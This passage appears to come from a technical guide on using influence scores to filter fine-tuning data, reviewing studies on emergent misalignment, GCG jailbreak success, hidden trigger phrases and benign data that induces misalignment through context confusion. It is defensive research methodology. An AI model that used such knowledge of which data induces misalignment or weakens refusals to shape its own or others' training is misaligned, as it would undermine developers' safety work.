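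**Models being compared should train for the same number of steps.** A smaller dataset gives fewer steps per epoch, so a model trained on it may have changed less only because it trained less. The difference in steps had almost no effect when Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of the data, but it mattered a lot for tiny selections. One per cent of their data was 59 examples, or about four steps, while their learning rate took ten steps to reach its maximum. Models trained this way barely became misaligned. When they repeated the examples to match the full number of steps, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment of the full dataset, and the least influential 1% produced very little.

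A model trained for a hundred passes over the same 59 examples may memorise them, so with a very small budget the comparison is worth running both with and without repetition.

### Testing on questions the target never used

A developer who uses the same questions to build the target and test the model may select data that changes the answers to those questions and little else. To detect this, the developer can split the questions before any scoring, using one part to build the target and the other to test the model.

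Paulo and colleagues built their target from 22, 36 or all 44 of their evaluation questions. For each version, they ranked the data by influence, split it into tenths and trained models on each tenth. The relationship between influence and misalignment was very similar in all three versions. This is reassuring, but they tested every model on all 44 questions, so at least half of the test questions had also been used to build the target.

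Another of their experiments is closer to a true held-out test. They divided the questions into three types: personal advice, safety, and the model's opinions and world view. Rankings built from one type predicted misalignment on the other two, with only a small advantage when the types matched, so the scores reflected something broader than the particular questions. But the same judge graded both the answers used to build the target and the answers in the final test, so a quirk of the judge could have affected both. A second judge or some human grading would help rule this out.

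A safety test should use new attacks as well as new questions. Reddy and colleagues built their target from SafeRLHF responses and tested on requests from JailbreakBench, a separate benchmark, under two attacks that were not used in the scoring. The developer also has to rerun any attack that adapts to the model, such as GCG, on each retrained model.

### Measuring what was not targeted

Selection can improve the target but damage something else. Reddy and colleagues found examples of this among the filters they compared with their own. Removing 20% of Tulu 3 with the harm contrast lowered the success rate of GCG attacks on Llama 3.2 1B by less than three points, but it also lowered the model's score on GSM8K mathematics problems from 33.4 to 23.5. The three runs varied widely, so the true loss may be smaller. Filtering with the content judge made Olmo 2 1B refuse more harmless requests,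 57.3% compared with 49.5% before.

A developer who measured only attack success would have missed both. A usefulness filter may damage refusals without the developer noticing, so the developer should test those too.

### The 2024 tests of influence functions

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) challenge influence scores most directly in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct with LoRA adapters on small datasets where they knew which examples should matter. They then took a model's response to a new prompt and checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was of the expected kind.

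In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples with 20, 60 or 230 ordinary instructions and traced harmful answers back to the data. They compared the plain inner product of gradients, two approximations to the inverse-Hessian formula (one of which is DataInf), and a score based on the similarity of the model's activations. The table shows the percentage of times the top-scored example was harmful. Random guessing would pick a harmful example at a rate equal to the share of harmful examples in the mix.

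| Model | Harmful share | Inner product | DataInf | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50% | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 | 25% | 29.2 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Mistral | 50% | 82.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Mistral | 25% | 35.0 | 7.5 | 98.3 |
| Mistral | 8% | 21.2 | 10.0 | 96.0 |

The gradient methods did little better than guessing in several rows and sometimes did worse. They also did poorly at matching emotions and types of grammatical change, and at finding examples with the same hidden trigger phrase when the data contained several triggers. But on arithmetic problems, they matched the type of calculation at least 94% of the time.

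Activation similarity scores nearly perfectly in the table for the single best match, but selecting data requires finding more than one. Li and colleagues also counted how many of the 20 top-scored examples were harmful. In the 8% mix, the share with activation similarity was 51% for Llama 2 but only 16%, or about three examples, for Mistral. It was 10 to 14% with the gradient methods and would be 8% with random selection.

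Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. One concerns the damping constant $\lambda$. They argue that with LoRA the Hessian has low rank, so that

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

and the Hessian drops out of the score. This would explain why the methods with a Hessian did little better than the inner product, but not why the inner product itself did badly. The approximation also fails in any direction of high curvature, whatever the rank. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a curvature of 10, the left side is about 0.1 and the right side is 10.

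They also point out that the formula assumes fine-tuning reaches a clear optimum, which it may not, and that the gradient methods were unstable over the course of training. The first point is a fair criticism of the formula, but less so of a one-step score, which doesn't assume an optimum.

Their last reason is that changes in parameters don't correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters the same distance (0.13), yet only the harmful data eliminated its refusals. However, an influence score depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, roughly what two perpendicular changes of 0.13 would produce.

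### Why later retraining tests gave better results

In the 2026 retraining experiments, similar scores could change a model's behaviour in the predicted direction. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of success. Li and colleagues mostly assumed that an example of the same kind must be the most influential. On the mixed career advice, however, the score that was better at identifying bad examples was slightly worse as a filter.

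The two studies also used different targets. Li and colleagues traced one response at a time, using the loss on its full text. The gradient of a harmful step-by-step plan also reflects its English, numbered list and helpful tone, which a harmless set of instructions shares. In one case, the top-scored example for an answer about insider trading was an explanation of linear regression. Paulo and colleagues averaged over hundreds of graded answers and subtracted what the answers to each question had in common.

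Gradient length may also have mattered. A plain inner product favours examples with large gradients, so a few benign examples could rank highest for almost every harmful answer. That would explain how a method could find harmful examples 0.1% of the time when guessing finds them 8% of the time. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by using cosine similarity.

These explanations don't fully account for the 2024 results, because Li and colleagues also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and the activation scores gave better models for emotions and grammar. It would take fairly little compute to rerun their harmful mixtures with cosine similarity and a contrast between harmful answers and refusals, then retrain without the top-scored examples. Until someone does, a developer should treat a gradient score as unproven on a new task and include activation similarity in the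 comparison, since it takes little extra work.

### Using one model's scores to train another

Xia and colleagues explain that data selected with one model should work for another if the inner products between examples' gradients are roughly the same in both, a condition that follows from the one-step formula. For a small model's simple ranking to suit the final model, it is enough that the inner products come in roughly the same order in both.

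Their own results met this condition well. They used Llama 2 7B to select data for Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, and compared this with using each model to select its own data. Averaged over three benchmarks, selection with Llama 2 7B's scores beat random selection by 2.6 points, and selection with each model's own scores beat it by 2.1. Even Pythia 14M, which is far too small to do the tasks, could be used to select useful data for larger models in the same family.

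*In2Core* also reports that scores from the smaller Gemma and from Phi-2, which had very different pre-training data, transferred to Mistral 7B. However, it measured perplexity on the same 250 conversations that guided the selection. The SafeTulu test is stronger because it used separate requests, on which scores from Qwen 3 0.6B improved the safety of Llama and Olmo models. But Reddy and colleagues didn't compare these scores with ones from Llama or Olmo, so their experiment doesn't show whether another model's scores help as much as a model's own.

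Paulo and colleagues made that comparison for emergent misalignment. For OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, filtering a model's training data worked clearly best with that model's own scores. With another model's scores, the difference between removing the most and least influential examples was usually still in the expected direction, but it was smaller. Scores from models in the same family were not reliably more similar than scores from models in different families.

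A larger scoring model didn't reliably help either. Scores from Qwen 2.5 14B recovered only about half the gap that the 7B model got from its own scores. Reddy and colleagues found something similar when they used models not trained on insecure code to distinguish it from secure code. The AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

Reddy and colleagues think the target may explain why transfer works in some studies and not others. Their reason is that the link between insecure code and harmful answers on other subjects is indirect and probably depends more on the particular model. An example that teaches a model to find an answer in a passage may have much the same effect on any model, but the effect of bad career advice on opinions about world government depends on how a model happens to connect the two.

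The target can't be the whole explanation, though, because Paulo and colleagues used the same 44 questions for all three sets of bad advice and agreement between models still varied a lot. Most rank correlations were between 0.3 and 0.6 for advice about cars, while some were negative for careers and education. The pool also matters. LESS and SafeTulu selected from large, varied collections, where models may agree about broad differences such as the type of task. Every example of career advice in the main EleutherAI experiments was bad, so any agreement between models had to be about much finer distinctions.

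To separate these causes, someone would have to try several targets with the same pool and pair of models, retraining each time. Xia and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, and results from the borrowed scores were never more than 1.2 points below those from the models' own scores. But all three targets were losses on correct answers, and none of the four studies compares a target of that kind with a broad harmful trait on the same pool. A developer can get a rough answer for a particular project by scoring a few thousand examples with both models. If their rankings agree about as well as those from two seeds of the final model, the smaller model is probably safe to use. If they agree much less, the developer should retrain on both selections before relying on the smaller model's scores.

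### When the effects of examples don't add up

Scores for single examples can be exactly right and still lead to a bad selection. In *Most Influential Subset Selection*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) study how to find the group of training examples whose joint removal changes a target most. They prove that picking the examples with the highest individual scores can fail even in linear regression, where the model is a weighted sum of its inputs.

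One cause is duplication. Each point in a regression has a leverage $h$ between 0 and 1, which measures how strongly it pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the data contains $c$ identical copies of a point, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

If two copies of an example each have a leverage of 0.4, removing both moves the fitted line 6 times as far as removing one, because a single remaining copy still keeps the line near its old position. A method that adds up the copies' individual scores would predict that it moves twice as far.

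Conversely, two examples may each raise a prediction when removed alone, but raise it less when removed together than one of them does by itself. Hu and colleagues call this cancellation. They add that influence functions underestimate the effect of points with high leverage, even when only one point is removed. Scores can correlate well with true effects overall and still be wrong about extreme examples, which are the ones a selector picks.

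Duplicates also cause trouble when a developer adds data. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that LESS gives two identical examples the same high score and counts the benefit twice, although the second copy probably teaches the model much less.

Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive method that removes one example, updates the scores and then chooses the next. They report that it helped on real data and with neural networks, but it only partly solves the problem and takes more compute. For a language model, a developer could realistically rescore the pool two or three times.

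To find out whether interactions matter, the developer can split the examples marked for removal into two random halves, then train without the first half, without the second, and without both. If removing either half alone lowers the unsafe rate by two points, removing both should lower it by about four when the effects are additive. A drop of ten would suggest that the halves contain substitutes for each other, so removing only part of the set would achieve little.

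### Harmless examples that cause harm elsewhere

Data can pass every check of its individual examples and still make a model misbehave. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, September 2026) showed this with behaviour that is right in one setting and wrong in another. For example, it is sensible to advise researchers to keep their data so that others can repeat the work, but the same advice may not be sensible for the private data of a mobile app's users.

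Bakman and colleagues built three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The first recommended keeping or sharing research data, the second recommended selecting farm animals by sex, and the third described risky acts such as animals jumping from cliffs. A language model judged each example in its own context, and they removed those it considered misaligned, generally under 1%. They then fine-tuned four models with three to eight billion parameters and asked them about users' privacy, equal treatment of men and women, and people's physical safety.

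| Subject of the test | Misaligned before (%) | Misaligned after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety, Qwen models | 6.3–6.9 | 17.0–18.3 |
| Physical safety, Llama models | 20.9–25.8 | 27.2–31.4 |

The change barely showed up in general tests. On the standard questions for emergent misalignment, no fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time, so a developer who ran only those questions would have concluded that the data was safe.

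Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training examples, which probably raised the rates. Rewording the privacy questions lowered the rates, but they stayed well above their levels before fine-tuning. Bakman and colleagues also report the effect in Dolly, an existing instruction dataset, so it isn't limited to data built to produce it.

Adding general safety data didn't reliably help with privacy, even with four safety examples for every training example. Bakman and colleagues report that adding good answers about the affected subject did help, as did showing the model such answers in the prompt.

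This failure comes from judging examples by their content and doesn't by itself show that gradient scores would fail. A gradient score aimed at privacy might well flag the advice about research data, because it measures the effect of training on an example, not whether the example is acceptable. Bakman and colleagues didn't test this, and the developer would first have to think of privacy as a target. Developers can look for such targets by listing the habits a model would learn from the selected data, such as "keep everything" or "choose by sex", and writing questions from nearby settings where each habit would be wrong.

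### From a symptom to the next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the highest- and lowest-scored examples has the same effect | The ranking is mostly noise | Rescore with another seed, a larger target set or another estimator |
| The filtered model beats the full-data model but not random removal | Less data or fewer training steps | Retrain with equal steps and several random removals |
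| Only the questions behind the target improve | The target set is too narrow | Rebuild the target from half the questions and test on the rest |
| Attack success falls but harmless requests fail | The model refuses more in general | Add a usefulness target and retrain |
| The scores work for the scoring model but not the final one | The two models rank examples differently | Score a sample with the final model and compare |
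| Removing part of a set does little, but removing all of it does a lot | Near-duplicates or other substitutes | Group similar examples and rescore after each removal |
| Every example looks acceptable but the model misbehaves in a related setting | Context confusion | Write questions for that setting, then add good answers about it to the training data |
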